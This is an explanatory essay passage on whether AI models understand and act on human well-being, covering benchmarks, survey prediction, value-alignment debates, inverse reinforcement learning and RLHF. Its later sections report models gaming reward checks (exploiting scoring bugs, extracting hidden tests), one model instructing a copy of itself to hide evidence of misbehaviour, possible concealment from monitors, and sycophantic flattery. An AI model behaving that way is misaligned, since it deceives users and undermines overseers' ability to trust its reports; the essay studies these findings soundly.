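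OpenAI's o3 scored highest in July 2025, with 72 out of 100, and Llama 3.2 1B scored lowest, with 44. No model reached 90 in every dimension, a target that Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. The average score across all the models was highest for finances (81) and lowest for faith (35), and it was also low for meaning (56) and character (58).

The low faith score doesn't mean that the models know little about religion. o3 answered 74% of the questions about world religions correctly, but it got only 43 for its advice on faith and 25 for the way its other advice dealt with faith. Leaving this dimension out would raise its overall score from 72 to 78. A judge with different views might have marked the same advice up for not bringing religion into a question about money. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) presents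 a version of the benchmark that openly adopts one tradition's account of flourishing. (It gives the original scores as ranging from the high 40s to the high 80s, but the original overall scores run from 44 to 72.)

It is also doubtful whether the advice scores measure understanding. The table compares the best and worst models overall.

| Dimension | o3, correct answers | o3, advice | Llama 3.2 1B, correct answers | Llama 3.2 1B, advice |
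|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 80% | 91 | 9% | 85 |
| Relationships | 69% | 89 | 27% | 83 |
| Happiness | 89% | 56 | 41% | 58 |
| Meaning | 68% | 60 | 22% | 50 |
| Health | 78% | 92 | 23% | 88 |
| Finances | 94% | 89 | 26% | 78 |
| Faith | 74% | 43 | 28% | 35 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, did no better than chance on the four-option health questions, but its health advice scored 88, close to o3's 92. The gap is so small that the judges were probably rewarding a style that even a very small model can imitate. The advice itself may still have been fine, since good everyday advice doesn't require much knowledge of anatomy.

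The questions with correct answers have problems too. GPT-4o mini, which Hilliard and colleagues used as a judge, scored 6% on the character questions, where guessing would score about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the format of the questions rather than ignorance of right and wrong.

The benchmark tests single replies to one person and leaves out effects on jobs and the environment. Ruan and colleagues point out that such evaluations do not yet connect a model's output to what happens in society. A model could give the woman excellent advice about loneliness without any information on how many of her neighbours are lonely.

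### Predicting what people report

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict people's answers to a life-satisfaction question. They drew 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, interviewed between 2017 and 2022. They wrote a profile of each of these 64,000 people from up to 46 items, including age, income, health, religion and trust in the police. They then asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B how satisfied each person was with life, from 0 to 10, without giving the models anyone's real answer.

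For comparison, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used two simple statistical methods, ordinary linear regression and Lasso, a variant that drops unhelpful variables. They fitted both to 80% of the sample, including people's real answers, and tested them on the rest. The average error in predicting a person's answer was 1.37 points for both methods, 1.57 for GPT and Llama, and 1.80 for Gemma, the worst. They compare Gemma's extra 0.43 points of error to the effect of losing a job or getting married.

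This comparison favoured the regressions, which were fitted to about 51,000 real answers. The better language models came within 0.2 points of them without seeing any of those answers. The prompts also asked for a score from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have slightly increased the models' errors. The averages show that a city with survey data should use it, but they are weaker evidence that the models have learned little about life satisfaction.

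More worryingly, all the methods did worst on people who rated their satisfaction 4 or below, and this was clearest for the language models. These are the people a government usually most wants to find. The models also gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people feel they have, and too much to education and democracy. They correctly predicted that unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction, but exaggerated the effects.

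Differences between countries almost disappeared in the models' predictions. Average reported satisfaction, adjusted for people's circumstances, ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, and Llama's within 0.2. The models underestimated reported satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Some of the real variation may come from differences in how people use the scale, but a model that predicts people's answers should predict those differences too.

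Pataranutaporn and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the models learned mostly from text written in rich, well-connected countries, which is consistent with their larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. The second is that the models applied nearly the same relationship between income and satisfaction everywhere, although in the survey extra income goes with a bigger rise in satisfaction in poorer countries.

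The other explanation is that models generalise from the similarity of words. To test this, the researchers invented pairs of habits, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. They gave the models made-up research papers in which one habit raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it, and then asked about five intermediate habits that the papers did not mention. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted smoothly across the five habits and reversed when the researchers swapped the two effects. Claude's predictions shifted much less.

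Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on linguistic associations instead of conceptual understanding. The experiment with unicorn voices is weak evidence for this, because a person who knew nothing else about them would probably guess the same way. The models' overestimate of education is better evidence. Public writing treats education as a mark of success, but in surveys it adds little to satisfaction once researchers account for income, health and marriage.

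Researchers also tried to correct Claude's predictions by telling it that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people elsewhere. Its errors there fell substantially, but its predictions for Latin America also changed, though the statement had not mentioned that region. Such corrections also require knowing the survey result beforehand, which defeats the purpose of using a model where nobody has done a survey.

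Newer models still have part of the problem. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six of them in September 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemma 4 31B. The models predicted the well-being of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories, based on their profiles. Among people at the same income level, real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The models' predictions varied less, with average standard deviations from 0.86 points for GPT to 1.64 for Gemini.

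Even a good predictor would show some of this narrowing. If two women have identical profiles and one answers 4 and the other 8, the best single guess for both is 6. Powdthavee confirmed that regressions narrow the range too. The narrowing still matters to anyone who treats the predictions as a synthetic population. For example, a planner who used them to count residents who would answer 3 or below would often get the number wrong.

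Poor people's answers vary more than those of people with higher incomes, and all six models correctly reproduced this pattern. To find out why, Powdthavee removed income from 2,000 of the profiles and ran Claude again. The pattern hardly changed, so Claude could reproduce it from other details, including education, work and hardship. A city could use such predictions to decide which neighbourhoods to survey first.

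### Predicting what a policy would change

A model can predict people's answers closely and still be wrong about a policy's effect. Suppose residents' average satisfaction is 7.0 before a bus route closes and 6.5 afterwards. A model that predicts 6.8 both times is off by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, but it misses the 0.5-point drop. A model that predicts 8.0 and then 7.5 is off by a full point each time but gets the drop exactly right.

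Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku on data from experiments with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Earlier researchers had run the experiments to test 11 ways of influencing climate beliefs, support for climate policy and environmental action. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their errors in estimating the effects of the 11 interventions were about twice as large as the regressions' errors, at about 9 points compared with 4. Across countries, the models' accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to their accuracy on effects (a correlation of 0.10).

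Choosing the method that best matched people's answers could make the forecasts worse. When Li and Ji gave the models examples from similar respondents, the models predicted individual answers more accurately, but their errors about effects grew in eight of nine cases. For Claude's forecasts of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44. One reason may be that the models' predictions tie action too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in GPT's predictions.

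Matching an effect can also be too easy a test, because many interventions do very little. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (0.81). In 58 of 156 comparisons, GPT-4 came reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the real effect. Someone who always predicted "no effect" would have passed the same test in 42 of those 58 and failed in the other 16. Those 16 are about ten times as many as expected from a model that didn't respond to the interventions at all, so GPT-4 had some real predictive ability.

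Shao and colleagues also tested a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments in which people learned how widely others support climate action. The model matched three of four effects on people's intentions, but predicting no effect in every case would have done equally well. It underestimated how much the information changed people's beliefs about what others think and do. Those beliefs shifted by 0.065 standard deviations in the model's answers and by 0.351 in the real participants.

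The best result so far comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models economists' registered study plans and compared the models' forecasts with results first published after each model's knowledge cutoff. Half of GPT-6 Astra's 862 forecasts, which covered 21 papers, were within about 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. Its mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1, 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers, and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty well, and the ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time.

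Astra clearly did better than a prediction of no effect, which answers part of the objection from Shao and colleagues. But even this accuracy is too low for the city's street plan. Life satisfaction has a standard deviation of about two points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 0.1 points, twice the drivers' expected gain from the plan. The loss to the fifty people without cars, at two points each, is much larger than a typical error, so a model might well forecast it if somebody thought to ask about those people separately.

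Vivalt's trials also differ from a policy for a whole society. Nearly all of them were randomised experiments, which compare people who receive a programme with people who don't while their surroundings stay much the same. A new street plan can also change rents, shops and where people choose to live. The outcomes ranged well beyond well-being (one question was about how pricing schemes would affect the share of shop visitors who bought something), and the detailed plans that Vivalt selected may be easier to forecast than a vague proposal. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which models predicted economic field experiments but had blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved, as all three are in many social policies.

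None of these studies compared a model's forecast with what a real policy did to the well-being of a whole population. That would require a forecast made before the policy began, repeated surveys, and a similar place without the policy.

### Weighing one person against another

Even with perfect forecasts, the city would have to decide whose gains justify whose losses. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that can represent well-being as many different goods and reason about the trade-offs between them. It also calls for people and communities to keep control over what counts as an improvement. Researchers can study the trade-offs current models make by asking a model to choose between outcomes many times and looking for a pattern.

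In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked AI models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, but consistent choices can still be unfair. When the researchers calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American lives.

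That ratio is less informative than it sounds, because it depends on how the researchers turned choices into numbers. They assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives *N*:

U = a ln N + b

Here *b* measures how much a model favours a nationality, and *a* measures how strongly its choices respond to the number of lives. Suppose *b* is 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States. If *a* is 1 for both countries, the model values one Japanese life as much as 1.6 American lives. If *a* is 0.2, the same bias raises the ratio to ten. A large ratio can therefore come from a modest bias in a model whose choices depend little on how many people are at stake. That insensitivity would be a serious fault in a planner, but it is a different fault from strong prejudice against Americans.

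Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences models express can change with small differences in how a question is laid out. When a model must choose between two groups, a slight lean looks like a firm preference. Letting the model call them equal can give quite different results. Forced choices are still relevant, since a hospital with one free bed must choose between two patients even if it considers them equal. But if how much a model values one group relative to another changes with the layout of the question, a city can't rely on that value or even reliably correct it.

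How well models divide resources also depends on the task. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked several models, including GPT-4o, to divide goods among people. The results often differed from human preferences about fairness, and the models failed to use money to even out unequal shares. Some models did much better when they chose from a list of divisions. A planner could therefore get a fairer budget by asking one of those models to choose from several drafts than by asking it to write its own.

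## Whether understanding well-being is enough

Current models' mistakes about well-being may shrink as the models improve. Suppose the city had a model that made no such mistakes and knew what every resident would lose if the streets closed. Many people expect that it would leave the streets open, because it would know that nobody wanted them closed. If they are right, the way to make AI safe for a society is to make it smarter.

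### The argument that it would know better

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. An AI could remake a society against people's wishes only if it were extremely intelligent.
2. An AI that intelligent would know that people don't want a destructive solution.
3. An AI that knew this would not choose one.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) criticises a scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the scenario, programmers tell a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to maximise human happiness. It finds that the easiest way is to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore replies that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call an AI that proposes it superintelligent.

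That supports only the second premise. To support the third, Loosemore argues that any capable AI would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities can be wrong and its designers make mistakes. If the programmers told it that the jars were one of those mistakes, it could continue only by treating its conclusion as infallible. He calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks that no intelligent system could accept it. An AI built to follow it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take far more context into account. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicts more cautiously that the redesign would make the AI "(probably) safer".

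This works for an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers meant, because their protest is strong evidence that the plan is wrong, but it fails for an AI whose goal is a formula. Suppose the councillors tell the city's system that they never wanted the streets closed. The system compares plans by the number of recorded deaths, and the protest gives it no reason to expect more deaths if the streets are closed. It can allow for errors in its forecast, recheck the numbers and still close the streets, all consistently with its goal.

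Loosemore also suggests code that checks each plan with the programmers first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had called such code a good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why the AI would do that before consulting them. He has a point, since a rule against acting without approval is different from a goal of getting as much approval as possible. But somebody has to build that rule into the system, because intelligence alone doesn't provide it.

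One reply to Loosemore on the internet forum LessWrong is that the jars were only an illustration. Designers can probably guard against a particular disaster once somebody has described it, but they can't list every possible disaster.

The first two premises are open to doubt as well. A system doesn't need great intelligence to close the streets if the city has already given it control of the traffic lights and permits. In *Beyond Competence*, Iashvili (2024) argues that a "merely intelligent" AI could cause a disaster. He also denies that present models understand morality at all. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he describes them as competent without comprehension, like a pocket calculator that is good at arithmetic without understanding it. His example is Google's Gemini, which answered that misgendering Caitlyn Jenner was never acceptable, even to avert a nuclear apocalypse.

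One absurd answer is weak evidence about language models in general. For the city, whether a model can identify the plans residents would reject also matters more than whether it truly comprehends. Iashvili expects comprehension to make AI safer because an AI capable of self-doubt could talk itself out of a bad plan, or a person could talk it out of one. He grants that it might still misbehave, as people do. His hope depends on the third premise, that an AI will be reluctant to carry out a plan if it understands what is wrong with it.

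### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the standard reply in the title of his essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he argues that programmers write an AI's goal at the start, when neither they nor the AI fully understand human values. The programmers' imperfect understanding still determines what the AI does long after it has come to understand those values better.

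Programmers could tell an early AI system to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out, but they would still have to describe "the right values" in terms the early system can already use. If their description is slightly wrong, the AI will later adopt whatever values fit it.

*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives an extreme example of this reply. It describes an AI whose only objective is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. The AI understands happiness perfectly. It could predict how a person would feel in any situation, and it could rewire itself to feel happy. It still makes cubes instead, because making itself happy would not produce more of them.

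A person who devoted her life to titanium cubes might come to see it as a waste because she also wants meaning and joy, and her friends could appeal to those wants. The cube maximiser has no such wants, and it isn't wrong about any fact, so learning more facts would not correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a very good driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you would like to go.

The city's system could likewise understand exactly what the woman's Sundays with her sister mean to her and use this only to predict how hard she would fight the closure of her bus route.

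The description of the cube maximiser contains no contradiction, so the third premise isn't true by logic alone. The example doesn't show that anybody is likely to build such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares give the maximiser a single objective for simplicity. Whether training produces anything like it is an empirical question.

### Whether great intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals, could in principle go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers think instead that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to have good goals, whatever goals its designers gave it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the orthogonality thesis against two objections.

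The first argument is that moral reasoning is a kind of reasoning. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI better than us at all other thinking should also be better at asking whether its goals are worth pursuing. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so an AI would normally learn to do both.

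Dung replies that this concerns ability, whereas the thesis is about motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have no reason to, because giving it up would normally mean fewer paperclips. People sometimes revise their deepest aims, but Dung suggests that AI may differ because its goals come from a training process separate from its reasoning.

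The second objection, from Olle Häggström, draws on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would be motivated to act well. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement motivates.

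Dung answers that the link between moral judgement and motivation is a claim about which judgements count as moral ones. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and never feel moved to follow it. People who accept the link can agree that she could exist, but they say she isn't sincerely making moral judgements. They would have to say the same about an AI that declared killing wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, which Dung writes is "not comforting."

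Dung also appeals to how engineers build AI now. With reinforcement learning, they can train a system to score very well on almost any reward function, including a pointless one. A program rewarded for video-game points may learn to drive in circles collecting them instead of playing the game. He leaves open whether almost any reward function could also produce a system that can do a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If only some could, having such broad ability would limit which goals the system could have.

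A weaker form of Railton's suggestion could therefore still be true. Dung shows that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but the training that makes an AI capable might also tend to give it decent ones. Language models are the obvious place to look for this tendency, because they get much of their ability from human writing.

### The dispute over language models

Barnett argues that these models have already made part of the problem easier. He grants that MIRI always expected an advanced AI to understand human values and thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But MIRI's writers also described the difficulty of stating human values in a form a machine could use. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of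 AI.

GPT-4 answers ordinary ethical questions sensibly and usually does what people mean. An engineer could therefore describe an outcome to a similar model, ask whether the outcome is good, and use the answer as a rough value function. Barnett expects this to work about as well as asking an average person.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In his view, the hard part was always getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. Because human wishes are complicated, a lot has to be put in correctly.

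Another critic points out that a very short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders answer that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and follow all of its reasoning. This is an advantage, but the system still has to act on the advice, and an intensive search for the plan with the highest rating can go wrong as it did with Gao and colleagues' reward models.

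Barnett's standard is also too low for a whole society. An average person can tell that flooding a room is a bad way to fill a cauldron, but not how a street plan will change the lives of a million people, or how much the drivers' gains should count against the losses of fifty others. The experiments on forecasting and fairness suggest that current models can't reliably make these judgments either.

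Both sides make concessions. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone has fully solved the problem of stating them. He later wrote that careless wording had helped readers misunderstand him. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early. Soares accepts that one possible reason for pessimism, that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI, does not apply to language models.

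Vojta Kovarik sides with the critics but concedes the most, since he thinks current language models do care about our preferences. He worries about whether more powerful models will do so robustly, meaning that their concern extends correctly to new situations, survives much stronger optimisation and doesn't compete with other aims. He would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's rules, without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

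Kovarik's version of the dispute is more useful because it concerns behaviour. Researchers can check whether a model that can tell what people want still does what they want when something else would score better. Nobody can settle whether GPT-4 "really" cares by arguing about the word.

### What trained models do

Some evidence supports the premise that knowledge leads to good action. Barnett admits in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4's apparent ethics could be fake, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour extends naturally to new cases, as a person's would. He adds that this doesn't prove that smarter AIs will be easy to align. He relies on how one model behaved in use, when models mostly answered questions.

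*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained chat models using feedback from another AI model, which judged answers by a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants and expressed no interest in power, although the principle doesn't mention power. So training can turn a general idea about human good into different behaviour in specific cases. But the researchers judged the models by what they wrote in conversation, where a model can write kind words without having to act on them.

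Models have done less well in tests where they can gain by ignoring what people want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models from several developers handled software and AI research tasks. METR had first tried the tasks on people and AI agents to check that the instructions were clear. Some models still got impossibly high scores by *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend. They exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up. When METR asked, the models correctly said that users would not want this, and they disavowed cheating.

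This is the most direct evidence against the third premise. The models could tell what the users wanted and did something else. An optimist might answer that a model that condemns a shortcut when asked may not have thought about whether it was acceptable while working. In that case the model failed to pay attention, and a reminder might fix it.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong and colleagues, offers some support for that answer. The researchers altered the automatic tests for existing programming tasks so that the tests conflicted with the instructions. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, gives the example of a function that must return both 4 and 5 for the same input. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating. On one set of tasks, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

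The 92% doesn't measure how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But the drop to 1% shows that the model could stop, and that whether it did depended heavily on the wording of the request. That is more encouraging for a programmer, who can write a better prompt, than for a city, which would have to foresee every situation in which its system needed the reminder. Catching the cheating afterwards is also unreliable, since AI monitors detected 86% to 89% of attempts on simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on more complex ones.

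The problem persists in a newer model. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls its flagship. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. As it had for Claude Mythos Preview, METR used them to estimate the length of task that Sol can complete about half the time.

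It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
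|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement and notes that the prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats. Still, checking only whether Sol passed the tests gives an estimate more than 20 times as high as also checking how it passed them.

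METR did not report whether Sol could tell, in these runs, that its methods were unwanted, so the table is weaker evidence against the third premise than the 2025 disavowals. Other observations suggest that Sol sometimes could tell. METR saw it reason about being in an evaluation. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Those attempts are hard to explain unless the model had some representation of a person who would object.

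Cheating on a coding test is very different from harming a society, and none of these models had a goal as simple as the cube maximiser's. Training gave them a mixture of tendencies, some helpful, which varied with the prompt. This fits neither the claim that understanding leads to good behaviour nor the claim that a model which understands us will be indifferent to what we want.

METR finds it reassuring that Sol's faults were so visible, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse ones. But METR would worry if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of cheating could therefore mean that training had aligned a model more closely with what people want, or that it had made the model better at hiding its cheating. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish the two, and that outsiders would need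 deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

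## Teaching an AI what is good for people

A model that can tell what people want doesn't necessarily act on it, so developers try to train it to. The model usually learns from what people do, from how they rate its answers, or from principles that a company or a group of citizens has written, rather than from a goal written as a formula. None of these sources directly shows what is good for people, so developers have to assume some connection, and that assumption can be wrong.

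### What a smoker's purchases reveal

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high total score from a reward function, which scores actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The method is attractive because people leave many records of their behaviour, such as bus tickets and shopping receipts.

Suppose Dan buys a packet of cigarettes every morning. Perhaps a day's smoking gives him 3 units of pleasure and he counts the damage to his health as 2, so each packet is worth +1 to him. Or perhaps he counts the damage as 10, but in the shop he gives future harm a quarter of its proper weight. The packet then seems worth 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, although by his own values it is worth −7. Both explanations predict that he will buy a packet every morning, but an assistant that believed the first would keep buying him cigarettes,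 while one that believed the second would help him quit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which contains all of the person's biases and turns *R* into behaviour, π = p(R). Any behaviour is consistent with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Dan's behaviour is therefore consistent with loving cigarettes, hating them or caring only about stamps. Watching him for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the system knows what he would do in every situation.

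Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- Dan wants nothing and buys cigarettes automatically.
- Dan wants to do exactly what he does, and does it perfectly.
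- Dan wants the opposite of what he does, and is perfectly bad at getting it.

Each of these absurd accounts needs only a description of Dan's behaviour and a few extra lines of code, and no explanation of the behaviour can be much shorter. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to an account's length, so for every sensible account of Dan's values, there is one about as simple that reverses them. A sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of his biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it.

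To choose between the explanations, the system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, such as "what a person regrets afterwards was probably a mistake". Anybody who sees Dan throw away a packet and buy another the next day will assume something like this, but his purchases can't prove it. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently.

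Much inverse reinforcement learning uses a cruder assumption, that people usually choose what is best for them and err only at random. In a common version, the odds that Dan buys a packet of cigarettes are e^v to 1, where *v* is how much better off he is with it. If he buys on nine mornings out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the system infers that *v* is about 2.2. If his addiction gets worse and he buys on 19 mornings out of 20, the estimate rises to 2.9, as if cigarettes had become better for him.

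In 2026, Cross and colleagues still relied on Armstrong and Mindermann's result when they stated that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Language models, however, also learn from text in which people describe addiction and regret, so they probably pick up many of the assumptions that people use to understand Dan. The absurd explanations are therefore much less of a threat in practice. But these assumptions come from the people who wrote the text, and we can't tell by watching Dan whether the assumptions are true of him.

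### Approval and benefit

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people which answers they prefer, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually start by training the model on good answers written by people or by other models. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where *r* is an answer's score. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

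The rater judges an answer soon after reading it. She can tell whether advice about her marriage is clear and kind, but not whether following it would leave her better off a year later. The reward model therefore learns to predict approval, and developers have to assume that approval indicates benefit. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that the method does not favor any system of values. It trains a model to be honest or to flatter, depending on which the raters reward. Flattery by a model is usually called *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

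On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

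OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It later said, more cautiously, that several changes that looked good separately may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal was the main cause.

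It does show why ordinary checks can miss the problem. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI trusted those results over the testers. User approval was a poor test for sycophancy because people can like a model that flatters them.

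Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that the problem went well beyond one update. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly took a side, 47% endorsed the act.

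To see how this affects people, Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

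Nobody knew who had been at fault in these private quarrels, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used quarrels in which the forum had judged one person to be wrong, and the effects were larger. However, the participants only imagined being the person judged wrong. All three experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from one chatbot's criticism rather than the other's flattery.

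In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot to separate these effects. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had twelve conversations about matters where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

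| Outcome | Result in the sycophantic group |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher |
| Finding the conversations helpful | Higher |
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the chatbot | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | Lower, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |
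| Intellectual humility | No clear difference |

The loss of social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. About 16% of people with a chatbot didn't finish the trial, though the rate was similar in each chatbot group. Ruan and colleagues note that the published results mainly compare one chatbot with another, so they provide little evidence on whether people would be better off without any. In another experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single sycophantic conversation were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than those who had a neutral one. This suggests that criticism did explain part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

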